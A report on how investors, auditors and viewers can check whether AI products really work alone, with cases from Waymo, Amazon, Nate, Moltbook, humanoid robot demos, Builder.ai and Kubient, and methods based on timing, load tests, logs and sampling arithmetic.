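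California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, instead counts "stoppage events", which are stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights, and Waymo's cars asked for confirmation at dark junctions faster than agents could respond. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company blamed the resulting backlog for delays and congestion. Waymo at first said the number of stoppages was confidential. Three weeks later Waymo (2026) told the commission that it had logged 1,593 in 11 hours, during which 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area.

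After more than 96 per cent of the stoppages, the car continued "driving fully autonomously". That description is correct under J3016's definitions even if an agent had just told the car it could go. Waymo added that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, and that without an expert review of each stop, nobody could be certain in every case that the agent's help had been necessary.

Because of the 120-second threshold, the commission's count depends heavily on how quickly agents respond. They normally answer within seconds, so a car could receive advice 20 times in a day without recording a stoppage, though the same requests might produce 20 stoppages on a day when the agents were overloaded. The commission's count is useful to a city that wants to keep its junctions clear, but checking an autonomy claim requires a count of every request that a person answered.

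Companies testing autonomous cars in California used to report every disengagement to the state's DMV, meaning every time the autonomous mode switched off, even for routine or precautionary reasons. The DMV decided that these reports gave little insight into safety and now asks instead about cases in which a test driver takes over because the system has failed. Neither count measures how much a car depends on advice from remote assistants, because the autonomous mode stays on while they give it.

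### Amazon's checkout-free shops

In Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, cameras and shelf sensors record what shoppers take, and Amazon charges them after they leave, without a checkout. In April 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, while Amazon's internal target was 50. Amazon called this account inaccurate and said the reviewers' main job was to label video to train the system. It said they checked purchases in only a small minority of visits, when the software could not determine what a shopper had taken.

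Both accounts could be largely true. If reviewers watched most of the 700 recordings after Amazon had charged the customers, they were preparing training data, as the voice assistant's transcriber did, and their work had no effect on those sales. If they watched the recordings before the charge and could change the bill, the intervention rate was about 70 per cent. The rate would be the same even if Amazon also used the labels for training, since a reviewer can correct a bill and produce a label in one viewing.

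A log of each visit would settle the matter if it recorded:

- when the shopper left
- which items the software had listed before anyone looked
- when a reviewer opened the video, and what the reviewer changed
- when Amazon charged the customer

An investigator could then count the visits in which a reviewer acted before the charge and divide by all visits in 2022. The log would need to cover every visit or a random sample, because a selection of difficult cases would make the rate too high. The investigator should also calculate how often reviewers changed the list of items. If they checked 700 of 1,000 visits and changed 10, the software would be close to working alone and Amazon might be able to drop most of the checks, but it could not do so if they changed 400.

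Some corrections may have come after the charge, as refunds. These don't count towards the intervention rate for the original bill, but they lower the unaided success rate because they show that the software got the bill wrong. Amazon's explanation would be much more convincing if the reviewers' software gave them no way to alter a bill, directly or through a colleague.

### Three rates from the same thousand orders

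Truthful rates can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose the dinner-ordering app from the start of this report receives 1,000 orders in a week. The software can't read some restaurants' websites, so it passes 150 orders to clerks, who place them by hand. It fills in the other 850 itself. Operators review 650 of those before they go out, approving 550 unchanged and correcting 100. Nobody at the company touches the remaining 200. Restaurant staff telephone customers to sort out mistakes in 30 orders, all of which an operator had approved.

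| What the company advertises | Calculation | "Autonomy rate" |
|---|---|---|
| Orders completed without restaurant staff stepping in | 970 ÷ 1,000 | 97% |
| Orders filled in by our AI that our operators left unchanged | 750 ÷ 850 | 88% |
| Orders in which no person acted between request and result | 200 ÷ 1,000 | 20% |

The 97 per cent figure doesn't count help from the company's own workers, and neither did Presto's figures. The 88 per cent figure excludes the 150 orders that the software couldn't begin and doesn't count approval as help. Only the 20 per cent figure follows from the formula for the intervention rate, which is 80 per cent here. Even that figure doesn't measure how well the software works alone. If 20 of the 200 untouched orders arrived with the wrong food, the unaided success rate would be 18 per cent.

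The 20 per cent figure could also make the software look worse than it is. Operators approved 550 orders without changing them, and restaurants had to sort out only 30 of those, so the other 520 might have gone through just as well without review. The company could test this by sending a random selection of orders without review and counting the mistakes. Until it does, it can publish the counts along with its chosen percentage. A restaurant owner could then work out how often her staff will have to step in, and an investor could work out how many orders the company must pay somebody to handle.

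## What demonstrations, trial use and timing can show

An investor who asks directly about human help can still get a false answer. US authorities allege that this happened in February 2020 to a venture capital fund considering an investment in Nate, a New York start-up. Nate's app was supposed to let users buy goods from any online shop with one tap, using AI to fill in the checkout forms. A fund employee asked Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, for the company's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that success ranged from 93 to 97 per cent, and was above 99 per cent for the customers and websites Nate was targeting. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), people were completing virtually all of Nate's orders by hand at the time.

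The law firm White & Case, which represented Presto, notes in *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* that Saniger has pleaded not guilty to parallel criminal charges. The authorities' claims about what happened inside Nate are therefore allegations.

### A test purchase that worked

Besides answering the fund's employee, Saniger arranged for the employee to buy something from an online retailer through the app before the fund invested. The purchase appeared to succeed, but the SEC alleges that Nate was sending its orders to contractors, mostly in the Philippines, who entered them manually. The fund invested $4 million in April 2020. Another fund had invested the same amount six days earlier, after Saniger told it that an average order took only ten seconds.

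Nate allegedly made sure that such tests went well. The SEC says that Saniger required engineers to stand by during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that staff could promptly complete any orders those people placed later. According to White & Case, prosecutors also allege that he told the teams entering orders to prioritize investors' test purchases. In June 2022, Malique Morris reported in The Information's *'AI' Shopping Startup Exaggerated Tech Capabilities to Potential Investors* that Nate sometimes placed ordinary customers' orders hours after they had clicked the buy button.

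In June 2021, the month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee who worked on automation told Saniger in an internal message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025) that Saniger restricted access to a Nate dashboard showing this rate and gave false reasons for doing so, including that the data was a trade secret.

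Saniger's answer to the fund did contain a warning sign, because the percentage he gave wasn't a count of real orders. He told the employee to ignore failures caused by declined cards and missing stock, and to assume "a user base that fairly represents the entire world". The fund could have asked how many orders Nate received the previous week and how many of those no person had worked on. Saniger could have given false numbers, but the fund would then have had a precise statement to check against the company's records.

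### Why ten successful orders prove little

Suppose a shopping app that works alone completes 95 per cent of its orders, and one with hidden clerks completes 99 per cent. If orders succeed or fail independently, the chances of ten successes in a row are:

> working alone: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60
>
> with hidden clerks: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Ten successes are therefore one and a half times as likely if clerks are helping. An investor who first thought the two explanations equally likely should now put the chance of hidden help at about 60 per cent. The successes are weak evidence of hidden help, even though they seem to show that the system works on its own.

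A failure would be better evidence that the app works alone, because failures are five times as likely without clerks (5 per cent against 1 per cent). Nine successes and one failure would favour the autonomous app by about three and a half to one. But a vendor who knew this could stage a mistake or two, just as the Linköping researchers could fake a system crash.

The ten successful orders all but rule out a service that completes only a fifth of its orders, which would have about one chance in ten million of getting all ten right. But they show only that the service works, which may be all a customer who just wants the shoes needs to know. Someone who wants to know whether a person or software is doing the work needs a test that the two would pass at very different rates. If software would complete a certain order within five seconds 95 per cent of the time, and a clerk would do so 1 per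 cent of the time, then a single order completed that quickly is 95 times as likely if software is doing the work as if a clerk is.

### Orders from strangers, at all hours

A VIP list works only if the vendor recognises the tester. An investor can get around it by asking friends with no connection to the fund to buy things they want anyway, using their own email addresses, cards and phones. If three in ten ordinary orders took more than an hour, ten such purchases would include at least one slow order 97 per cent of the time. The investor can also place similar orders through an account the vendor knows. If those are consistently faster, the vendor is treating its testers differently and should explain why. If all the orders are equally quick, the vendor may still be using clerks, with enough of them to serve everyone promptly.

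The tester should time each order until the retailer confirms it, because an app can display "order placed" immediately and do the work later. The tester can learn more by opening a small online shop and ordering from it through the app, since the shop's records will show when the visitor opened the checkout page and when the order arrived.

Owning the shop also helps a tester detect simple automation presented as AI, which order speed can't reveal. In autumn 2021 Nate began completing a significant share of its orders with bots, simple programs that the SEC describes as much less advanced than the AI Saniger had advertised. They worked only on websites Nate had specifically trained them for. Nobody has to step in when a bot succeeds, so such an order could pass every test for hidden people even though the claim about AI was false. But Saniger had told investors in a presentation that bots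 crash whenever a shop permanently changes its design. A tester who rearranges the checkout page between two orders can find out whether the app can still complete a purchase.

Testers often try a service in the middle of the night, when workers in another time zone may be on shift. At 3 a.m. in New York it is mid-afternoon in Manila. Test orders therefore need to cover all 24 hours, as well as weekends and public holidays in the countries where a vendor might hire. A rise in waiting times at the same hours each day could reflect shift changes or busy periods among customers.

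Outside events sometimes test a system better than any tester could. PhilSTAR Life quotes the indictment as saying that a natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 created a backlog of Nate purchases, and that Saniger had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania as a backup. There is no obvious reason why a disaster in the Philippines would delay software that fills in forms on American shopping sites, so anyone recording Nate's order times that month could reasonably have asked who worked for the company there. But the backlog alone wouldn't have shown what share of orders needed a person, and a vendor with call centres on two continents is harder to catch this way.

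### Tasks too fast for a person

An investor could have tested Nate's advertised speed by timing a purchase until the retailer confirmed it. The SEC alleges that manual orders took substantially longer than the ten seconds Saniger quoted, and CBS News, citing the indictment, reports that he also promised purchases in under three seconds.

The tester has to pick the product at random at the last moment and send the request all at once, so that an operator doesn't get the kind of head start that Kelley and the operator of the Nottingham vacuum robot had.

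A correct result within a second or two rules out a person who read the request and then did the work, but not someone who corrects the result afterwards. If the app confirms a shoe order instantly and a clerk changes the size ten minutes later, the tester has to check the shoes that arrive, as well as the confirmation, to detect the change.

### Sending 1,500 orders at once

Many tasks are slow enough for a person to do, and for those a tester can use numbers instead of speed. Suppose a vendor has 300 clerks who each need three minutes for an order. Together they complete at most 100 orders a minute, or 1,000 in ten minutes. If 1,500 orders arrive together, the last one takes 15 minutes:

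> time until the last order = number of orders × minutes per order ÷ number of free clerks

The tester learns most by sending batches of different sizes. A batch of up to 300 orders takes three minutes, because each clerk has at most one. Beyond that, each additional hundred orders adds a minute. From this pattern, the tester could estimate that about 300 people were free to help. Software with plenty of computing capacity would finish 1,500 orders almost as quickly as one.

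The daily total is much less informative, because clerks can spread the work over the day. Nate pitched investors a product that could handle 10,000 transactions a day, according to CBS News. At three minutes each, that is 500 hours of work, which 63 people could do in eight-hour shifts. Prosecutors allege that Nate used hundreds of contractors.

A load test also works poorly when people handle only some of the orders. If the software completes 1,200 of the 1,500 orders by itself and sends 300 to the clerks, each clerk gets one and no queue forms. A tester who records the time of every order, not just the average or the slowest, could still notice that 1,200 took a few seconds and 300 took about three minutes. The slow orders would then need an explanation, which might be that they all came from one retailer with a slow website.

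Orders can queue for software too. Ten servers that each need six seconds per order also complete 100 orders a minute, so the last of 1,500 would again take 15 minutes. Limits on how many orders a retailer accepts per minute, or how many requests an AI supplier allows, can have the same effect. A vendor may also delay orders deliberately, for example so that shops don't mistake them for an attack.

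The time for a single order helps to separate these explanations:

| What limits the service | One order alone | Last of 1,500 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 300 clerks, three minutes each | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 10 servers, six seconds each | 6 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Deliberate three-minute delay, ample computing | about 3 minutes | about 3 minutes |
| Ample computing, no delay | seconds | seconds |

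Software with both a deliberate delay and limited capacity would look just like the clerks, so a 15-minute wait is only a reason to investigate further. The buyer can ask the vendor to remove the delay, rent more servers and repeat the test. Processing 1,500 orders correctly in a few seconds would be strong evidence against hidden clerks, because people can't work that fast.

Such a test should have the vendor's consent, because a large, unexpected batch of orders could take a small company offline, burden the shops that receive them and expose the tester to legal trouble. Asking permission gives the vendor time to bring in more people, but a buyer can make that expensive by agreeing on the batch size and a four-week window while keeping the hour secret. To finish 1,500 orders in three minutes whenever they came, the vendor would need 1,500 clerks on duty day and night, or about a million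 hours of labour over the four weeks.

A company's busiest days can serve the same purpose. In late 2021 Nate offered new customers $50 to spend, and people opened multiple accounts to collect it, according to The Information. Orders surged until the promotion ended around Christmas. An investor could have used Nate's records of how long each order took in those weeks to see how the service behaved under load, without running an artificial test.

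### What posting times revealed on Moltbook

Someone who can only watch a system, and can't choose when to send it requests, has much less evidence of whether humans are secretly helping it. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its agents appeared to found a religion about crustaceans and write manifestos against humanity, and screenshots spread worldwide as evidence of emergent machine behaviour. Security researchers then found that roughly 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Journalists at 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent.

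In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate the Moltbook accounts that people steered from those that ran by themselves, using only the times of their posts. The agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals to read the site and decide whether to post. On Moltbook, these intervals were at least four hours long. Li reasoned that a person who tells an agent to post immediately will disturb this rhythm.

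Li measured the disturbance with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of about 0.2. If it posts several times in half an hour and then stays silent until the next day, the coefficient rises well above 1. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

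The data covered 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents over 14 days, but Li could not classify the 82 per cent of agents that had posted fewer than five times. Of the other 9,838, the method classed 15.3 per cent as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as in between.

Li had no list of accounts whose operation was already known, so nobody could count how many of these labels were wrong. Promotional language and other signs of human involvement in the posts didn't match the timing labels. The main support for the method came from a security breach that took Moltbook offline on 31 January. When the site returned on 3 February, the agents needed new login credentials. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li concluded that human-operated accounts had returned first, as would be expected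 if the method worked. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Li attributes a rise in the autonomous share after the restart to autonomous agents resuming before people did.

The outage may also have created some of the irregularity it was supposed to explain. Li calls it a 44-hour shutdown, but the times given in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. An agent that posted every four hours for the whole two weeks, except during those 68 hours, would have a coefficient of about 1.6 and count as human-influenced even if nobody ever prompted it. Li describes removing only gaps shorter than one second. If the outage stayed in the data, frequent posters active before and after it would look irregular, and many of them would be among the accounts that came straight back.

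An agent's own choices can also make its posting less regular. If it wakes every four hours and has a 50% chance of posting each time, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is about 0.7, which is too high for it to be classified as autonomous.

Li also looked for the first account to post about each of six viral themes and found that none was clearly autonomous, but only four of those accounts had a usable timing label. Since 15.3 per cent of classified accounts were autonomous, four chosen at random would include no autonomous account about half the time. Li reports more direct evidence from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most viral screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

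Regular timing doesn't prove autonomy either. A person could write a message and have the software post it on schedule. Owners can also direct their agents through files that set the agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules, and some do so much more precisely than others (*When Agents Talk*, 2026).

Extreme speed is better evidence, but only that software submitted the text. *Autoreflection* (2026) examines an account called eudaemon_0, which posted 6,224 comments in 11 days. Nearly half of the gaps between comments were under five seconds, and some comments of 500 to 760 characters arrived thousandths of a second apart. No person types that fast, but someone could still have chosen the subject or prepared the text beforehand.

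Li found a similar pattern in four accounts that wrote about a third of all comments in the first part of the study. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li thinks one person ran all four accounts with a script, though the comments varied more than this explanation would suggest. If Li is right, a person was behind all of the posting even though it was fully automatic.

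### Robots with someone at the controls

A load test reveals little about a robot demonstration, because 20 robots need only 20 operators. Response speed is also less informative, because an operator wearing a headset can see what the robot sees and react in real time. *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024) distinguishes between robots that follow preset instructions, robots that act autonomously and robots that a person controls remotely. An audience may not be able to tell which kind it is watching.

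A live demonstration rules out editing but not a remote operator. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Elon Musk told guests that the company's humanoid robot was "not a canned video" and would walk among them and serve drinks, PC Gamer reports. This was true, but according to Fortune (2025), people were apparently controlling some of the robots, a fact Tesla had not advertised. One robot told a guest that it was "assisted by a human" and "not yet fully autonomous".

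Telling a guest at the bar doesn't inform the people watching online or the analysts who write about the company. The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024) reports that Gene Munster, an investor who attended, acknowledged the idea of remote control and said he had been "fooled", though he still thought the event had shown the robot's potential. Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley believed the robots had relied on human intervention and told CNBC that they therefore hadn't shown "significant progress", according to Xataka On. A year later Musk was more explicit, describing a video of the robot practising martial arts as "AI, not tele-operated".

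1X disclosed more about NEO, its home robot, but still confused some of its audience. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tested NEO in October 2025, a voice explained that a remote operator was in another room of the building. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* reports that the test included a five-minute attempt to load a dishwasher, and that many people felt betrayed because operators had controlled the robot in large parts of 1X's launch videos.

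The reviewer Marques Brownlee pointed out that 1X had labelled two scenes in which the robot acted alone, when it answered the door and when it put away dishes. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes the reply from 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, that every action the video presented as AI was "100% autonomous". Viewers had to infer that a person might be controlling the robot in the other scenes. Labelling those scenes too would have prevented the misunderstanding with almost no effort.

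In May 2026 the robot maker Figure streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for many hours. Some viewers decided that people were operating them because one robot appeared to touch its head, as if its operator were adjusting a headset. TechRadar's reporter was not convinced. In The Star's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026), Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, denied any teleoperation and said the robot raises its left hand out of the way every time it turns left to take packages.

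Viewers could check that explanation by watching other left turns in the same recording. A learned movement should recur in the same situation, whereas an operator would adjust a headset at irregular moments. Even a movement that looks distinctly human wouldn't prove that a person was controlling the robot at the time, because companies train autonomous robots on recordings of teleoperated ones, and a robot could copy an operator's habits.

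The gesture is therefore poor evidence of fakery. The length of the demonstration is also poor evidence of autonomy, because the roughly 50 hours that Adcock said the robots had worked without intervention would exhaust a single operator but not a team working in shifts. Viewers with only the public evidence had to rely mainly on his word, but his claim was specific enough for a former employee or an inspection to contradict.

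Many companies don't say whether the robots in their videos are autonomous. On 28 October 2026 Token Runner, a small online outlet, covered ten videos from six robot makers and checked all but one, from 1X, for autonomy labels. Three videos, all from Figure, were labelled autonomous, one from AGIBOT was partly labelled, and five from Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH had no label. A missing label doesn't show that a person was in control. But Unitree had marked another post "Fully Autonomous" the month before, so it could have said whether its new robot was also autonomous in its launch video.

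Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, told Ars Technica in *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) to be very doubtful unless a company or paper explicitly says that a robot is completely autonomous. He also suggests checking the playback speed and whether the robot has practised in the same room. A viewer who wants to know how much the robot did alone can ask the company:

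- whether anyone could send the robot commands during the scene, and whether anyone did
- whether the scene is a single take at normal speed
- how many attempts the company made, and how many failed
- whether the robot had met the room and the objects before
- whether an outsider may choose the next object or cut the robot's radio link

The number of attempts matters because a robot that usually fails can still be filmed succeeding. In September 2026 Figure reported tests in 30 homes that were new to its robot. The robot succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts with one version of its software, and in 56 per cent with a version that had first learned from videos of people. If attempts are independent, a film crew would need 25 takes with the weaker version to have a 90 per cent chance of recording at least one success, and three takes with the stronger one. Either version could therefore produce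 a video of the robot doing the same chore perfectly without help.

Figure also said that it stopped any attempt in which a person had to step in for safety and counted it as a failure. The company reported these results itself, but a buyer can learn from them how often the robot fails and how Figure treats human help, and could repeat the test in another 30 homes.

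## Checking logs, staffing and costs

An investor who is about to put millions into a company can usually ask to see its records, which can settle questions that test orders leave open. Nate's investors tried the app, but the figure they needed was allegedly on a dashboard that Saniger kept restricted. An auditor, meaning anyone who examines a company's records for the people relying on its claims, should ask for seven things, in this order:

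| Request | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|
| 1. Raw logs of every task in the period | Whether a person acted between request and result |
| 2. The internal automation dashboard | The rate managers use themselves, and what it counts |
| 3. Contractors' invoices | How many hours of work the company bought |
| 4. Staff rosters | Who was on duty, when, and in what job |
| 5. Access lists for support tools | Who could open, change or release a task |
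| 6. Computing bills | Whether computer use grew with the number of automated tasks |
| 7. Interviews with engineers the auditor picks | How the work gets done, and which records are missing |

The auditor should start with the logs because they link a person's action to a particular task. The auditor should copy them in full before the company learns which tasks will be examined. The auditor can compare the automation rate on the dashboard with the logs and the company's advertising. If the rate is 60 per cent on the dashboard and 95 per cent in the sales brochure, the company should be able to explain what each figure measures.

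Companies keep invoices, rosters, access lists and bills for purposes such as paying wages and protecting customers' accounts. To hide the clerks helping its AI system, a company would have to alter all these records consistently, probably with help from several departments and at least one outside firm.

Interviews work best after the other checks, when the auditor has specific discrepancies to ask about. The auditor should choose engineers from the roster and talk to them without a manager in the room. It helps to ask an engineer to open a particular order that failed recently and explain what happened next, because the answer is hard to rehearse.

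### From orders to payroll

Suppose clerks do all the work for a shopping app with 10,000 orders a day, the volume Nate pitched to investors. At three minutes each, the orders fill about 63 eight-hour shifts a day. Covering those shifts all week takes about 88 clerks who each work five days. Over a 30-day month, that comes to 15,000 hours of paid work.

The people helping the system may work for another company. Presto's first drive-through system came from Hi Auto, which provided some human support, so those workers' wages would not have appeared in Presto's payroll. The auditor therefore needs a list of every supplier that handles a task, and the same records from each.

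The auditor can also start from the hours and calculate the largest intervention rate they allow:

> largest possible rate = hours paid × 60 ÷ (minutes per intervention × number of tasks)

If the app handled 300,000 orders in a month and the company paid for 1,500 hours of support work, clerks could have spent three minutes each on at most 30,000 orders, or 10 per cent. If they approved each order in 30 seconds, the same hours would cover 60 per cent. If the support tool records when a clerk opened and released each order, the auditor can check which estimate is closer.

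Invoices can also overstate human work. Builder.ai, a company that sold custom-built apps, gave its outsourced developers a coding tool that tracked their activity, and a fraud detection system flagged those who billed eight hours but had been active for less. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* quotes a former associate product director, Yash Mittal, who wrote that it took nearly two years to get this fraud under control. The tool's activity records could instead understate human work, because people can also work outside the tool.

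Every account on the access list should belong to someone named on a roster or an invoice. An account with no known owner may belong to a contractor the company didn't mention, and a shared login can hide a whole team. The auditor should ask for the list from the period under review, since a company can delete accounts before an inspection.

Computing bills can set an upper limit on how many orders the software completed. If the software sends 20 requests to an AI model for each order, 300,000 automated orders should produce 6 million requests. If the supplier's statement shows only 600,000, the software completed at most a tenth of the orders in the way the company described. Requests are a better measure than dollars, because prices change and large customers get discounts. A company that runs models on its own servers may pay the same amount whether the servers are busy or idle, so the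 auditor would need records of how heavily the company used them.

A low computing bill can disprove a claim of automation, but a high one may come from human workers using AI or from unrelated computing. The Stack reported that Builder.ai's last chief executive told staff the company owed Amazon $85 million and Microsoft $30 million. Even if all of that was for computing, it would be weak evidence of how much of a customer's app the AI had written.

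### How many tasks to examine

Staffing and computing records set limits on the intervention rate. To estimate the rate itself, the auditor can draw tasks at random from the log and check whether a person acted in each one. Suppose the auditor checks *n* tasks and finds no intervention. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

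> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With any rate above the bound, fewer than one sample in 20 would be clean. Solving the equation exactly gives the number of tasks that the auditor must check:

| Claimed intervention rate | Tasks needed, all without intervention |
|---|---|
| under 5% | 59 |
| under 1% | 299 |
| under 0.1% | 2,995 |

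The required sample sizes barely depend on how large the company is. A sample of 299 orders supports the same conclusion whether the company has handled a million orders or a hundred million.

But an honest company can easily fail this test. If people step in for 4 per cent of tasks, the claim of "under 5%" is true, but a sample of 59 tasks would contain no interventions only about 9 per cent of the time. A larger sample leaves room for some interventions. The auditor could accept one intervention in a sample of 93 tasks, or 80 in a sample of 2,000, which would put the upper bound at about 4.8 per cent. The auditor and the company should agree in advance how many interventions to allow, because a company that may ask for another sample after each failure will eventually pass.

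The arithmetic holds only if the auditor draws the sample. In the invented week of dinner orders, people intervened in 800 of the 1,000 orders, but the company could have handed over 59 of the 200 untouched ones and appeared to prove an intervention rate below 5 per cent. A random draw of just three orders would have included at least one intervention 99 per cent of the time. The auditor also needs a complete list of orders to draw from, and can check it by comparing its length with the number of payments the card processor recorded.

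The log must also record all human help. If half of all interventions go unlogged, 59 tasks with no logged intervention show only that the true intervention rate is below about 10 per cent. To look for such gaps, evaluators can have operators correct some test orders through every tool on the access list, then check which corrections the log records. This won't reveal entries that the company deleted earlier, so the log also needs to be tamper-proof.

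### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a Microsoft-backed company that investors had valued at about $1.5 billion, advertised an AI called Natasha that was supposed to make ordering an app as easy as ordering a pizza. When the company collapsed in 2025, news outlets around the world reported that 700 engineers in India had been posing as the AI.

The Financial Times traced the story to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no history of reporting. A finance writer then shared the claim with more than 500,000 followers on LinkedIn, and many publications picked it up. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, also repeated it, but published a correction in June 2025 after talking to former Builder.ai engineers.

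The engineers said that about 15 people had built a working code generator, which Builder.ai announced in December 2023. The generator used the language models GPT and Claude to plan a task, wrote tests before writing the code, and submitted the code for review only if it passed. Builder.ai also used 500 to 1,000 outsourced developers in countries including Vietnam, Romania, Ukraine and India to build apps for customers. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, this workforce was probably the source of the number 700.

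An auditor who only counted staff would have found hundreds of developers whichever account was true. To tell which was true, the auditor would have had to find out whether a person or a model answered customers' typed requests to Natasha, and could have learned this from the company's logs and access lists.

Builder.ai had not hidden its developers either. In 2018, when the company was still called Engineer.ai, its founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, told an audience in New Delhi that AI did most of the work and that over 26,000 engineers added the missing pieces. In a 2021 advertisement, Natasha promised to build apps with "my network of geeks".

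The more serious doubt was about how much the AI contributed. Purnell and Olson (2019), in *AI Startup Boom Raises Questions of Exaggerated Tech Savvy*, reported in The Wall Street Journal that current and former employees accused the company of exaggerating its AI to attract customers and investors. The Next Web's *This startup's 'AI' to build your apps* (2019) summarises the newspaper's findings. People familiar with the company said it had begun building its AI only two months earlier and was at least a year from using it in its main service. The company replied that it had never claimed to automate everything, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Should Engineer.Ai Be Blamed For Exaggerated Claims?*

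Duggal's own example shows how vague the claim was. He said that AI had done 82 per cent of the work on an app for the New Delhi event in under an hour, and that engineers then needed five weeks to finish it. Even one engineer working 40 hours a week would have accounted for over 99 per cent of the working time. The 82 per cent may have referred to lines of code or features, but an investor who took it to mean labour saved would have been badly mistaken.

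The former engineers' account doesn't contradict the reporting from 2019, because the code generator they described came four years later. The Pragmatic Engineer adds that by 2024 it would have been pointless to have 700 people impersonate an AI, because they would have needed 10 to 30 minutes for each reply, and if the company had pressed them to go faster, they would have used a language model anyway. This is a good argument against the viral story, but it doesn't show how much of a typical customer's app came from Natasha and how much from the outsourced developers. The former engineers also had an interest in defending work they feared would damage their careers.

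The allegations about revenue are separate from the question of who wrote the code, since a company can inflate its sales and still have working AI. Builder.ai told lenders to expect sales of $220 million in 2024, but actual sales were about $50 million, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025). The Edge Singapore reports that the board ordered a new review after Duggal asked for more money that December, and that the review put the year's revenue at close to $100 million. The review uncovered a problem, but its figure still seems to have been about twice the actual one. Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Faked Deals With VerSe to Inflate Sales, Sources Say* (2025) describes documents showing that Builder.ai and an Indian company, VerSe Innovation, had billed each other roughly equal amounts for years. Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in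 US for Auditor Communications* (2025) reports that US investigators have since demanded a former finance chief's communications with the company's auditor.

It remains unclear how much of Builder.ai's work Natasha did, and only a task-by-task count could settle that. The viral version of the story continued to circulate after The Pragmatic Engineer corrected it. *Builder.ai Collapses After Falsely Claiming AI Capabilities* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, states that the company relied on human labour "instead of AI", and its linked articles date from almost three months after the correction.

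### How Kubient deceived its auditor

Comparing documents works only if different people produced them independently. Kubient, a New York advertising technology company, gave its auditor a contract, invoices and test reports that matched because its finance chief had edited the reports, according to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2024).

Kubient's main product, Kubient Artificial Intelligence (KAI), was supposed to detect when software rather than people viewed online advertisements. In October 2019, Kubient agreed to scan data from another advertising company and its affiliate, and the other company agreed to sell Kubient different data. Kubient paid $1,300,336 and received $1,300,338.03, but neither side did any of the work, according to *Former CEO Of Kubient, Inc. Charged And Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

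To book the $1.3 million as revenue, Kubient had to show its auditor that KAI had scanned the data. Paul Roberts, the founder and later chief executive, had one employee create folders named after the two customers and fill them with other clients' data. He had another write "sample" reports, supposedly for bankers, using figures he supplied, including how much fraud KAI was said to have found. The reports presented employees' work as KAI's, although neither the employees nor KAI had analysed anything.

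The SEC alleges that the finance chief then noticed that the reports and the invoices showed different amounts of data. The finance chief offered to change the reports without asking why they differed. Roberts agreed, and the altered versions went to the auditor.

When Kubient sold shares to the public in August 2020, the deal accounted for about 95 per cent of its revenue. The company told investors that KAI was catching about 300 per cent more advertising fraud than the customers' existing suppliers. It raised $12.5 million, then another $20.7 million in a second sale that began on 22 December.

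The same day, an employee who had helped develop KAI opened the folders, saw that the data belonged to other clients, and told the chair of the board's audit committee. Roberts then wrote to the customers, admitting that the test "may not have" used their data and offering to repeat it. They declined, saying they had received "a ton of value". Three months later, Roberts assured the auditor in writing that he knew of no allegations of fraud.

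The auditor could have exposed the deception by looking inside the folders, as the developer did, or by asking for records of the customers' data arriving at Kubient. Interviewing an engineer the auditor chose might also have worked. Asking the customers for confirmation would probably not have helped, because Kubient had paid them as much as they had spent and they had no reason to complain. The bank records would also have confirmed the customers' payment, but the auditor might have noticed that Kubient had paid them nearly the same sum.

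Roberts pleaded guilty to securities fraud. In March 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Former CEO Of Kubient, Inc. Sentenced To Prison*). The SEC also charged the former finance chief and the former chair of the audit committee (SEC, *Paul D. Roberts, Joshua A. Weiss, and Grainne M. Coen*, 2024).

### What a trade secret justifies

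A company may say that the requested records contain trade secrets, and it may be right. Source code, instructions to the model, customer lists and suppliers' prices are worth protecting from an investor who might also back a competitor. Even an intervention rate can be sensitive, because a rival could use it to estimate the company's labour costs.

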